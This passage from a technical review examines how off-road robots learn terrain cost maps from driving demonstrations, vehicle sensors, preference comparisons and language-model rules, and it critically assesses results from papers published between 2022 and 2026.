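Zhu and colleagues applied the method off road, using a car with a 64-beam laser scanner. The network's only input was the height of the highest laser point in each cell of a 25 by 25 metre map. To test whether different driving would teach different costs for pits in the road, they trained three networks on 320 scenes each. In the first network's scenes, a person drove around the pits. The other two networks were meant for a hypothetical vehicle that could cross pits, and their routes were not driven but drawn artificially over real maps. One network's routes crossed pits only when they blocked the way, and the other's crossed all of them.

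The first network gave pits a higher cost than flat road, and the other two gave them a lower cost. The kind of terrain was the same, so the difference came from the routes, as in the road and cover examples from 2006. The lower cost is odd for the more moderate artificial driver, who crossed pits only when they were in the way and so was at most indifferent to them. The network had reproduced that driver's routes by learning a preference for pits that the driver didn't have. A cost below that of flat road makes the planner favor pits, and Zhu and colleagues report that the planned paths did cross them.

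Zhu and colleagues also included the car's heading in the model, so that the modeled car could move only in ways roughly possible for a real one. They compared the result with Wulfmeier's method using the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. The average distance fell from 6.9 to 4.3 on ordinary road and from 9.4 to 2.3 for the artificial driver who crossed every pit. Including the heading roughly doubled the computing time, to 0.9 seconds per training example on a graphics processor. Crusher's engineers had similarly found it helpful to replace Field D\* with the vehicle's local planner in training.

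### Overconfident costs and an adjustable risk level

A network with many thousands of parameters can assign a cost to a kind of ground it has hardly seen, with no indication that the cost is a guess. In 2023, Triest and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute addressed this by training an ensemble of 16 networks on the same driving demonstrations. The networks should agree where the demonstrations determine the cost, but may differ elsewhere because each started from different random parameters.

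The vehicle needs one number per cell, so the program combines the 16 costs using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At a level of 0.8, CVaR is the average of the highest 20 per cent of the values. At 0 it is the ordinary average, and at −0.8 it is the average of the lowest 20 per cent. This made-up case uses ten networks:

| | Costs from ten networks | CVaR −0.8 | CVaR 0 | CVaR 0.8 |
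|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | Ten networks: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tall grass | Eight networks: 2; two networks: 12 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

If the trail is five times as long as the direct route through the grass, the vehicle takes the direct route at the two lower settings and stays on the trail at the highest. An engineer can change this behaviour without retraining.

To speed up learning, Triest and colleagues replaced the softened planning equation with the controller used on their vehicle, model predictive path integral control (MPPI). MPPI simulates many slightly different sequences of steering and speed commands, then averages them, giving the lowest-cost sequences the most weight. The same weights are used to estimate the expected number of visits to each map cell, which takes 0.3 seconds per training example.

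The training data came from about an hour of aggressive driving in a large all-terrain vehicle, with another 15 minutes held out for testing. The baseline was a simple map that gives high costs to cells containing tall objects. Paths were compared using a modified Hausdorff distance, which averages the distances between them instead of taking the largest. This score fell from 3.22 with the baseline to 1.79 with the best networks, a reduction of 44 per cent. But linear functions of the same 12 terrain features, trained in the same way, scored 1.85, and one of the two types of network scored worse, at 1.97. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from learning the costs rather than from using a network. The networks were more useful for adjusting risk, because their predictions differed enough within the ensemble for the costs of slopes and grass to change with the risk level, whereas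 the linear ensemble's maps hardly changed.

On a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh, the safety driver had to take over seven times with the simple map and three or four times with the learned costs, depending on the risk level. These counts are small, and the simple map was a much weaker baseline than Crusher's engineered costs. The risk level replaces many hand-set numbers with one, but a person must still decide how much risk is worth taking to save time. With cautious settings, the vehicle avoided moderately tall grass where it could, and with bold ones it drove through taller patches. The number of interventions doesn't show which setting is best, and Triest and colleagues leave the choice as an open problem.

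### Showing the robot what not to do

An ensemble can show that a cost is uncertain, but it doesn't supply the missing information. In *CRESTE*, Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) obtained some of that information by asking people to identify bad paths. Their system drives a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, through parks, shopping areas, residential streets and some trails. It learns a cost map from demonstrations in much the same way as Crusher, though it isn't an off-road system in the same sense.

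Training has three phases:

1. Learn costs from the demonstrations alone.
2. Find examples where the planned path differs from the demonstrated one. For each, create several alternatives by randomly shifting points on the demonstrated path and joining them with a planner. A person looks at the camera image and marks the unacceptable ones, which the paper calls counterfactuals.
3. Learn the costs again from the demonstrations and the marked paths. Repeat the second and third phases as necessary.

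The correction compares the driver's visits with a mixture of visits from the marked paths, weighted by *α*, and from the model's own paths, weighted by 1 − *α*. In this made-up case, *α* is 0.5:

| Cells crossed | Pavement | Grass | Flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's path | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's path | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Path marked as bad | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixture of the last two | 7 | 1 | 2 |
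| Mixture minus driver | −3 | +1 | +2 |

Marking alternative paths through flower beds raises the cost of the beds, even though neither the driver nor the model crossed one. The ordinary correction would leave that cost a guess, as LEARCH did for ground that lay on no path. Marking a path also takes less effort than driving a new one, and nobody has to take the robot through the flowers. However, the alternatives stay fairly close to the demonstrated path, so they reveal little about ground farther away.

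The features came from a larger network, which Zhang and colleagues had trained to imitate vision foundation models. Those models are trained on enormous collections of internet images and distinguish many surfaces and objects without a list of classes written for the robot. With these features, the team needed only three hours of demonstrations.

At five test locations, the full system averaged about 1.8 interventions per 100 metres, compared with 7.4 for the same system trained without marked paths. That second version was trained with less human input, so the comparison cannot show whether putting the same effort into extra demonstrations would have worked as well. On a 1.9-kilometre route, the full system needed one intervention, while PACER+G, which combines learned terrain preferences with obstacle avoidance, needed 48 and ran out of time after 1.3 kilometres. Zhang and colleagues had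 to rebuild PACER+G because its code wasn't public.

The system has no memory of earlier observations, so it can't get out of a dead end. Zhang and colleagues also had to manually set the balance between following the learned costs and getting closer to the goal.

### Learning costs and filling in the map together

An onboard system must also handle ground its sensors can't see. Crusher's team handled unseen ground with a fixed rule, so the learned costs depended on that rule. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the unseen ground itself.

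The network learns to fill in ground that the sensors have not yet seen, a task called inpainting. At a given moment in a recorded drive, a bank may hide the ground behind it, but the vehicle scans that ground a few seconds later. The program combines the scans from the whole drive into a fuller map and trains the network to predict this map from what the sensors had observed by that moment. This training needs no human labels and provides data for far more cells than the driver's route touches. The same network also predicts a cost for each cell and a maximum speed, which it learns from how fast the driver crossed the ground.

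The team learned the costs with what they describe as a LEARCH-like procedure. They combined the maximum entropy objective with a single best path under the current costs, which they found with MPPI. As on Crusher, they corrected the costs by comparing two paths, here by taking the difference between the best path's visits and the driver's. They divided the drives into 50-metre examples. Dividing by distance instead of time kept slow, difficult stretches from becoming very short examples.

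The data came from about four hours of driving a full-scale all-terrain vehicle at two sites, in all four seasons. The network trained only on data from part of the first site. The scores below are modified Hausdorff distances from the drivers' paths, so lower is better.

| Method | Unseen part of first site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, no inpainting | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Small network, no inpainting | 1.52 | 1.50 |
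| Hand-written formula with learned weights, inpainted map | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Large network, costs and inpainting learned together | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Inpainting first, then a cost network | 1.30 | 1.38 |

Without inpainting, the large network did worse than the small one, probably because four hours of driving provides too little information about most of the map to train so many parameters. Inpainting made the larger difference. With an inpainted map, a formula engineers wrote for an earlier system, TerrainNet, performed almost as well as the networks once inverse reinforcement learning had adjusted its weights, and at the second site it matched the jointly trained network. As in 2023, learning the weights seems to have mattered more than using a network to determine the form of the cost function.

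The team then drove four of these systems over a snowy 1.4-kilometre course:

| Method | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no inpainting | 4 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Formula with learned weights, inpainted map | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| Learned together | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| Learned together, with adjustable risk | 1 | 0 | 4.49 |

*TravSUITE* claims in its abstract 80 per cent fewer navigation errors and 5 per cent faster driving. These figures fit only a comparison between the first and last rows of the results table. The 80 per cent apparently comes from adding collisions to interventions, which gives a drop from five to one but counts each collision twice. The 5 per cent matches the difference in top speed, while average speed differs by 4 per cent. The formula with learned weights needed no more interventions than the best network and was 16 per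 cent faster.

One incident does support the network with adjustable risk. There were traffic cones on the trail but none in the training drives. Both the formula and the network without a risk setting gave the cones too low a cost. With the risk setting, the network's uncertainty raised their cost enough for the vehicle to go around them. The program also adjusted the setting during the drive, allowing less risk at high speed and more when the vehicle made little progress. This deals with part of the problem left open in 2023, although engineers still choose the speeds at which the setting changes.

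The team acknowledges that it has not yet tested other vehicles or landscapes. The map also reaches only 50 metres in each direction, so the system needs waypoints from another source.

### Overhead maps and DARPA's RACER programme

Those waypoints can come from a prior map, as they did on Crusher. In *Trailblazer*, Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) learned such maps from public satellite imagery and aerial laser scans. Their network takes the terrain class, height, slope and laser reflection strength of each cell and produces a cost map. A version of A\* called Neural A\* then finds a path across the map.

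LEARCH requires only the planner's path. Training Trailblazer requires calculating how a small change in any cell's cost would alter the entire search, which ordinary A\* can't provide because it either examines a cell or doesn't. Neural A\* uses an approximation that lets the training program trace errors back through each step of the search. The error is the difference between the driver's path and all the cells that the search examined. Even a search that ends with the right path scores badly if it examined many other cells, so the network must learn both to match the driver's path and to limit the search.

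The team trained the network on 4,000 examples from a driving simulator, then on GPS tracks that drivers had uploaded to OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. The paper claims robust performance in extensive field tests but gives no distances, intervention counts or comparison with another cost map. Its terrain classes also repeat the old problem of grouping different surfaces together. A separate program sorts the satellite image into 19 classes, which the team merged into five. One of the five includes both impervious surfaces (such as paved roads) and woody plants, so the cost network can't tell them apart from the class alone.

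Trailblazer's field tests took place in North Carolina in association with DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). Trailblazer planned the long route, and a separate local planner handled nearby obstacles. RACER's documented role was much smaller than UPI's on Crusher. The Army Research Laboratory sponsored Trailblazer. In its next paper, the team thanked both DARPA and the Army laboratory without naming a programme. TravSUITE's main support came from DSO National Laboratories.

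### Taking the planner out of training

Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues reject the design of Trailblazer in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (July 2026). They object that inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a planning problem at every training step, which requires a manageable number of states and a model of the driver. Methods that trace errors through the planner also cannot be used with many of the planners that off-road robots use.

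The second objection applies to Trailblazer but not to LEARCH, which worked with both Field D\* and Crusher's local planner. The first applies more strongly to this paper's data, because the tracks came from unknown vehicles and nobody could say what a particular driver was able or trying to do. The dataset contains 1,130 kilometres of tracks in 299 scenes covering about 1,244 square kilometres. Two thirds of the distance lies more than 5 metres from the centre of any mapped road or trail.

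The new method learns directly from the driven tracks, without a planner. It treats the ground beside a driven route as unlabelled, whereas some older systems labelled it as bad, and it corrects for the good cells among the unlabelled ones. Suppose that treating every unlabelled cell as bad gives an average error of 0.30, that treating driven cells as bad gives an average error of 2.0, and that about 5 per cent of all cells belong to driven corridors. The good cells then account for 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10 of the 0.30, so the method penalises the network only for the remaining 0.20.

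The network has two outputs. One predicts where a driver would go between a given start and goal, and it learns from the driven tracks. The other rates how easily a vehicle could cross each cell. The planner uses only this second map, and engineers set most of its targets. The targets are 1 for mapped roads, 0.75 for driven tracks and about 0.5 for a slope of 30 degrees, with others for changes in height and for laser reflection. Although these targets have small weights and the tracks also shape the features that both outputs share, engineers are again deciding much of how slopes compare with roads.

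Viswanath and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on pairs of routes between the same points, one with many recorded tracks and one with few. With all the training signals, the network rated the popular route 0.20 higher on average. With the corridor signal alone, the difference was 0.02, and they concluded that tracks are not enough. But the corridor signal trains only the first output, and the test scored the second, which was untrained in that version of the network. The result is therefore little evidence of what a network could learn from driving alone.

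For the main comparison, the team used 356 tracks from 20 scenes kept out of training. The planner proposed four routes on each map, and the team scored the one closest to the driver's by Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog walk the two paths from start to finish without turning back. The new map averaged 61 metres, a hand-designed map with weights tuned separately for each site averaged 68, and Trailblazer, the earlier learned system, averaged 92. The new map therefore did 10 per cent better than the hand-tuned one without any adjustment to the site. Even so, 61 metres is a large deviation on tracks averaging 412 metres.

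In field tests, a Clearpath Warthog drove seven routes at up to 2 metres a second at two sites that weren't in the training data. On four of the routes, the team also ran its local planner without the long-range map.

| Four routes driven both ways | Total distance (m) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Person driving by remote control | 1,659 | n/a |
| With the learned map | 1,751 | 2 |
| Local planner only | 1,889 | 14 |

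Eight of the 14 interventions happened on a single route. On another, the local planner couldn't see the flat ground behind a levee, so the robot climbed the bank and came dangerously close to a lake. With the learned map, the robot went around. These results show the value of a prior map, which Crusher's run without one had already suggested. They don't show that a learned map is better than an engineered one, because the robot didn't drive with the hand-designed map. The learned map was also too cautious where grass gave way to brush, and it doesn't show changes since the images were taken. When a new heap of sand blocked one route, the local planner stopped the robot and the long-range planner found another way.

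### Old problems in the newer systems

These systems have largely removed the need to design features for onboard perception by hand, which Crusher's engineers had to do with LEARCH. Instead, they use more driving data, much of it collected for other purposes. Crusher's onboard costs came from about 3 kilometres of demonstrations, whereas the systems of 2023 to 2026 used between one and four hours.

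Learned costs still depend on the planner. CRESTE learns its costs with a model that moves between neighbouring grid cells, but the robot chooses among 31 fixed curves. Crusher's Field D\* costs had a similar mismatch. It may have hurt CRESTE's results less because the robot is small and a separate module prevents collisions. The long-horizon method avoids fitting its costs to any one planner, but this also means it can't correct costs that would lead a particular planner to choose poor paths.

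The balance between terrain and progress is also still tuned by hand. Triest and colleagues' 2023 planner added the terrain cost to the remaining distance to the goal, multiplying that distance by 20 in training and by 10 on the vehicle. Halving the weight makes the planner more likely to detour around rough ground than it was when the network learned its costs. On Crusher, changing the cost of unseen ground after training would have had a similar effect.

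Most of the newer cost maps also don't account for how the vehicle moves. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) classes inverse reinforcement learning among the methods that rate a place without regard to motion. A ditch then has the same cost whether the vehicle enters it slowly or fast. TravSUITE's speed map partly addresses this by setting a speed limit for each cell, but it can't represent a patch that is slightly unpleasant at 3 metres a second and much worse at 6.

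## Other sources of terrain costs: vehicle sensors, comparisons and language, 2019 to 2026

A robot can't learn terrain costs from demonstrations until someone has driven or drawn routes for it. Since 2019, researchers have also tried to get costs from the vehicle's sensors, from people's comparisons of patches of ground, and from written rules. They have raised several objections to relying on demonstrations.

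### The case against demonstrations

Demonstrations are scarce because they require a person, a vehicle and every kind of ground the robot will meet. In *SALON*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier system, Wild Visual Navigation, for needing such demonstrations. That system heavily penalises ground unlike any it has crossed, so a person has to drive the robot over each type of terrain first, and perhaps again for every new site and robot.

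Driving demonstrations also seldom include failures. A driver who goes 40 metres around a bog shows that crossing it seemed worse than the detour, but not whether the vehicle would have got muddy or sunk. The people who marked bad paths for CRESTE supplied some of this missing information, but they judged the paths only from images.

When two tracks at a fork both lead to the goal, a recorded drive shows only the one the driver took, so even if the driving is perfect, the data contain no evidence that the other was also good. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues studied this problem in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026). Their network predicts from a camera image which distant headings are worth driving towards. They added artificial examples to the recorded drives by using a planner to find routes to a ring of distant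 goals. The planner's cost map combined satellite imagery with data from the vehicle's driving.

On five courses totalling about 1.5 kilometres, an all-terrain vehicle needed 2 interventions and 326 seconds with this network, compared with 6 interventions and 519 seconds with a network trained on the drives alone. The extra routes may not explain the whole difference, because the networks also had different training losses, since the drives provide no labels for headings the driver didn't take. Both networks predicted headings rather than terrain costs, so the result is only indirect evidence about cost maps.

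Finally, costs learned from a set of drives are tied to the trade-offs the driver made. Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, point out that the difficulty of terrain depends on the robot and the mission as well as the ground, so no single label can be correct for every robot or task. A team that needs its vehicle to drive fast on one mission and protect its suspension on another would need two sets of demonstrations, or a way to adjust the learned costs.

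### Roughness measured on the vehicle

A vehicle can record how hard the ground shakes it, so nobody has to label the terrain by hand. In *How Does It Feel?*, Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022) trained a network on about five hours of these measurements from a large all-terrain vehicle. For each spot the vehicle crossed, they added up the power of the vibrations between 1 and 30 hertz in one second of vertical acceleration data. The network learned to predict this total from the vehicle's speed and the colour and height of a 2-metre square of ground. It could then assign costs to similar ground ahead.

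Tall grass can look rough in a laser scan because it produces an uneven cloud of points, but the ground underneath may be smooth to drive on. Measuring the ride avoids this mistake. In trials on courses of 400 to 3,150 metres, the learned costs reduced interventions by up to 57 per cent compared with a map that only marked obstacles. The network couldn't learn the cost of a tree, because the vehicle had never driven through one, so Guaman Castro and colleagues added a separate map that treated tall objects as impassable.

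SALON learns its costs during the drive itself:

1. A vision foundation model converts the camera image into features, which the program projects onto an overhead map.
2. When a wheel crosses a cell, the program stores the cell's features, the vehicle's speed and the measured roughness.
3. A Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates its own uncertainty, uses these records to predict the roughness of the cells ahead.
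4. When the store is full, the program discards a record of the most common terrain and speed instead of the oldest record. A long stretch of trail therefore doesn't push out the few records of gravel.

The cost of a cell is its expected roughness *μ* plus an allowance for uncertainty, which is based on conditional value-at-risk, as in Triest and colleagues' ensemble. If the prediction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the cost at a risk level of 0.8 is *μ* + 1.4*σ*. (The paper's formula has the variance in place of *σ*, which is probably a slip.) For example, if two patches of grass both have an expected roughness of 0.20, a familiar patch with a *σ* of 0.02 costs 0.23 and a new patch with a *σ* of 0.15 costs 0.41. Driving on the new grass reduces its *σ* and therefore its cost. In one run, SALON gave grass too high a cost until the vehicle had driven on some, but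 after less than 10 seconds the system could distinguish smooth vegetation from rough.

The method still needs some human judgement. A passenger rated terrains from 0 to 1 during a few drives, and the team chose the sensor weights so that the computed roughness matched these ratings. Someone also has to click on one tree, whose features the program then permanently associates with high roughness.

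### A direct comparison with demonstrations

Sivaprakasam and colleagues compared SALON with Velociraptor, the same group's inverse reinforcement learning system, which learns costs from demonstrations. An all-terrain vehicle drove five laps of a figure-of-eight course with each method. SALON lets the user set a limit on roughness, and the team tested two limits. The table gives five-lap totals for interventions and poor route choices, and averages for the other figures.

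| Method | Interventions | Poor choices | Speed (m/s) | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed formula for terrain shape | 23 | 7 | 4.7 | 0.27 |
| *How Does It Feel?* | 19 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.23 |
| Velociraptor (demonstrations) | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.27 |
| SALON, roughness limit 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.17 |
| SALON, roughness limit 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.23 |

Sivaprakasam and colleagues write that Velociraptor was faster but had more interventions. This is true only at the lower limit, where the difference was one intervention. At the higher limit, the two methods had the same number of interventions, and SALON was 8 per cent slower. SALON made fewer poor choices, but one of the paper's examples of a poor choice is driving through rough grass beside a trail, which is exactly what a roughness cost should prevent. The measure in the last column also favours SALON, because it is the quantity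 that SALON is designed to keep low.

A tie is still impressive given how little data SALON needed. The team estimates that the methods trained in advance used 100 to 1,000 times as much, while SALON started with one labelled tree and gathered the rest as it drove. At both limits, two of its interventions came in the first lap, when it had the least experience. This is good evidence that a robot can do without many demonstrations on a course like this one, but it comes from one course and few interventions. The systems' inputs also differed, since Velociraptor used laser data that let it see farther.

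### What roughness leaves out

Roughness is a plausible measure of wear and discomfort, but a person still has to decide how much roughness to accept for a faster trip. In SALON, the user does this by setting the roughness limit. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the average speed by about a quarter and the average roughness by about a third.

Roughness is a poorer measure of danger. A vehicle can sink in a smooth pond or roll over on a smooth, steep bank. The allowance for uncertainty doesn't solve this, because it covers only how rough the ground might be.

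Other sensor signals have different gaps. Singh, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *DGT-Map*, compare the distance a vehicle covers with the distance it should have covered at its commanded speed. If it falls short by a fraction *q*, the cost is

1 − exp(−4.5*q*²)

A vehicle that covers 4 metres instead of 5 has a *q* of 0.2 and a cost of 0.16, while a stuck vehicle has a cost of 0.99. Mud that slows the vehicle gets a high cost even if the ride is smooth, and a rocky track gets a cost near zero if the vehicle keeps up its speed, however rough the ride.

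A team can combine several signals, but then has to choose their weights. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* uses a weight of 0.8 for rollover risk and 0.1 each for time and energy. In this made-up case, a slightly different choice reverses the preference between two ways of crossing a ditch:

| | Rollover risk | Time | Energy | Cost with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Cost with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
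|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow crossing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.23** | 0.36 |
| Fast crossing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.27 | **0.24** |

Sensors can supply the first three columns of numbers. The weights are a smaller version of the tuning problem that Crusher's engineers had faced.

### Ground that is passable at one speed or in one direction

The main argument of *Learning When to Jump*, that terrain cost should depend on speed, applies to costs from any source. A vehicle may get stuck in a ditch at moderate speed but clear it by going faster. If the ditch has one fixed cost, the planner must either always avoid it or sometimes enter it at the wrong speed. Adding a separate cost for speed doesn't help, because the difference in cost between the ditch and flat ground would still be the same at every speed.

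The paper's solution is to give each cell a function of the speed *v*:

cost = *A* exp(−(*v* − *m*)²/(2*s*²))

Here *A* is the highest cost, *m* is the speed at which it occurs, and *s* sets how wide a range of speeds around *m* is also bad. With made-up values of *A* = 0.9, *m* = 3 and *s* = 1.5, a ditch costs 0.90 at 3 metres a second and 0.06 at 6.5. A network uses a height map to predict the three values for every cell, so the planner can compute the cost at any speed without running the network again. To create the training data, the team drove over the same obstacles at several speeds, mostly in simulation, where getting stuck is harmless.

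In simulated tests with two ditches and a bump, this method shortened detours by an average of 75 per cent compared with costs that ignored speed. Travel time fell by only about 5 per cent, so most of the avoided detours had added little time. In tests of a one-fifth-scale car on two real ditches, travel time fell from 15.4 to 13.5 seconds on one and from 5.0 to 2.0 seconds on the other. None of these tests included costs learned from demonstrations.

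A heavy vehicle may be able to descend a slope that it can't climb, so DGT-Map computes a separate cost for each of eight headings. On a simulated hill, the vehicle reached its goal in 16 of 20 trials with these costs and in 10 of 20 when the team averaged them over all headings. It also succeeded in 16 trials with a simple formula based on slope, so the benefit on this hill came from accounting for direction rather than from learning the costs. On a sharp ridge, where slope was less informative, the vehicle succeeded in 47 of 50 trials with the learned costs and in 26 with the formula.

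The objection is therefore to the form of the cost map. A robot could in principle use demonstrations to learn a cost that depends on speed or heading, but suitable examples are hard to get. A driver who always jumps a ditch at high speed never shows what happens at moderate speed, and few owners of a full-sized vehicle would be willing to test it.

### Ranking patches of ground

Comparisons are meant to make trade-offs easy to change. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2025) describes SPACER, a system in which the user clicks on two patches of an image, says which is better, and sets the strength of the preference between 0 and 1. The network takes a list of these comparisons and an overhead image, and produces a cost map in about 0.06 seconds. The user can change the robot's priorities by editing the list, without retraining the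 network.

Mao and colleagues trained SPACER on artificial maps assembled from 12 images of terrain. Each map had randomly chosen costs and a list of preferences consistent with them, so the network learned to infer costs from preferences in general. If patch 2 is worse than patch 1 and the strength of the preference is *a*, the relation between their costs is

*C*₂ − *C*₁ = ln[(1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*)]

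A strength of 0.2 gives a difference of about 0.4. However, a planner's choice of route depends on the ratio between costs. Costs of 0.1 and 0.5 differ by 0.4, as do costs of 0.5 and 0.9, but staying on the better ground justifies a detour of up to five times the distance with the first pair and 1.8 times with the second. A comparison between two patches therefore doesn't measure how long a detour the user would accept.

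The tests largely avoided this problem because Mao and colleagues rescaled each map so that its lowest and highest costs matched the correct ones. They then planned routes over aerial maps of seven environments and measured regret, the extra cost of a route compared with the best one. SPACER had the lowest regret in five environments. Its predecessor PACER, which uses only the order of preferences, not their strength, did better in the other two. The team had assigned the correct costs itself, so the test measured how well SPACER follows given preferences but not how well people can express their own by clicking.

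The comparison also had no baseline trained on demonstrations. The closest test is the one in which CRESTE outperformed a rebuilt version of PACER, but CRESTE had also learned from the paths marked as bad.

### Rules written in words

Language could make specifying costs even quicker. Schwaiger and colleagues list several systems that use language models to generate cost labels, including OVerSeeC, which produces cost maps from satellite images and natural language. Their own method starts with general rules about which of two terrains is easier to cross, then adapts to a particular setting using people's comparisons of points in images.

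A language model wrote 307 such rules. The method represents them with 16 prototypes, which are reference points in the feature space of a vision-language model. This kind of network gives matching images and descriptions similar features. Each prototype has a score from 0 to 1 for how easy it is to cross. An image patch's score is an average of the prototypes' scores, weighted towards the prototypes it most resembles. If a prototype scored 0.9 gets 70 per cent of the weight and one scored 0.5 gets 30 per cent, the patch's score is 0.78.

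Schwaiger and colleagues tested how often the scores disagreed with people's judgements on a set of outdoor images. In the figures below, two points count as equally easy if their scores differ by no more than 0.25.

| Source of the scores | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Written rules only | 26.3% |
| Image comparisons only | 12.8% |
| Written rules, then image comparisons | 12.3% |
| Earlier network trained entirely on image comparisons | 12.5% |

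Common knowledge about terrain therefore helped less than comparisons from the setting itself. The written rules helped most when there were few image comparisons and made little difference with the full set. Writing more rules didn't help either. Disagreement was 29.3 per cent with about 27,000 rules and no image comparisons. The prototypes could also be odd. One that the team's analysis described as a ditch received a high score for ease of crossing.

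The test measured only agreement about pairs of points. It did not involve planning routes or comparing the scores with costs learned from demonstrations. Finer preferences are also hard to represent, because training pushes toward a score difference of at least 0.5 whenever one point in a pair is easier. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, at most three levels of difficulty can satisfy this, regardless of how far apart the person thinks the levels are.

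A written instruction has a similar weakness. "Stay on the track unless the detour is long" is clear enough to a human driver, but a planner needs a numerical limit on the detour. Someone could write "three times the distance", but they would then be choosing cost ratios by hand again.

### What a driven route can still add

A driven route contains information about these ratios. If a driver detours over grass to avoid bushes, the cost of bushes relative to grass must be high enough to justify the extra distance. Ranking whole routes instead of patches could supply the same information, because routes differ in length as well as terrain. The best evidence that these ratios matter is still the 2006 experiment in which maps learned from example paths beat maps based on a trainer's cost labels.

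Routes can also reflect aims that the vehicle's sensors don't measure. The 2006 demonstrations taught the planner to keep under cover, which a roughness cost could not have done, since being visible doesn't make the ride rougher. A roughness cost might also fail to keep a vehicle off a flower bed, which may be softer than the pavement beside it. A person could state either aim in words, but would still have to say how much extra distance or rough ground it justifies.

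A small amount of driving is sometimes enough to learn terrain costs, as it was for Crusher's onboard costs. In *Learning Autonomy*, Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025) trained a local planner on about five minutes of driving in a simulator. At each moment, the planner chose one of 21 curves based on how much of each kind of terrain the curve crossed and how close it stayed to the intended path. In training, the driver chose only between mud and rock, rock and water, or water and impassable ground. In the tests, the planner also chose well between terrains that had not been paired in training, such as mud and water.

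But the simulator had already labelled every pixel with one of four terrain types, so the planner had very little to learn about appearance. The order of preference was also simple enough to write in one line. The experiment shows that demonstrations can take little effort, but not that they reveal preferences people can't state. To test that claim, researchers would need to have the same people drive over, rank and describe the same ground, then compare the routes a planner chose using each type of data. Neither Mao and colleagues nor Schwaiger and colleagues ran such a test.
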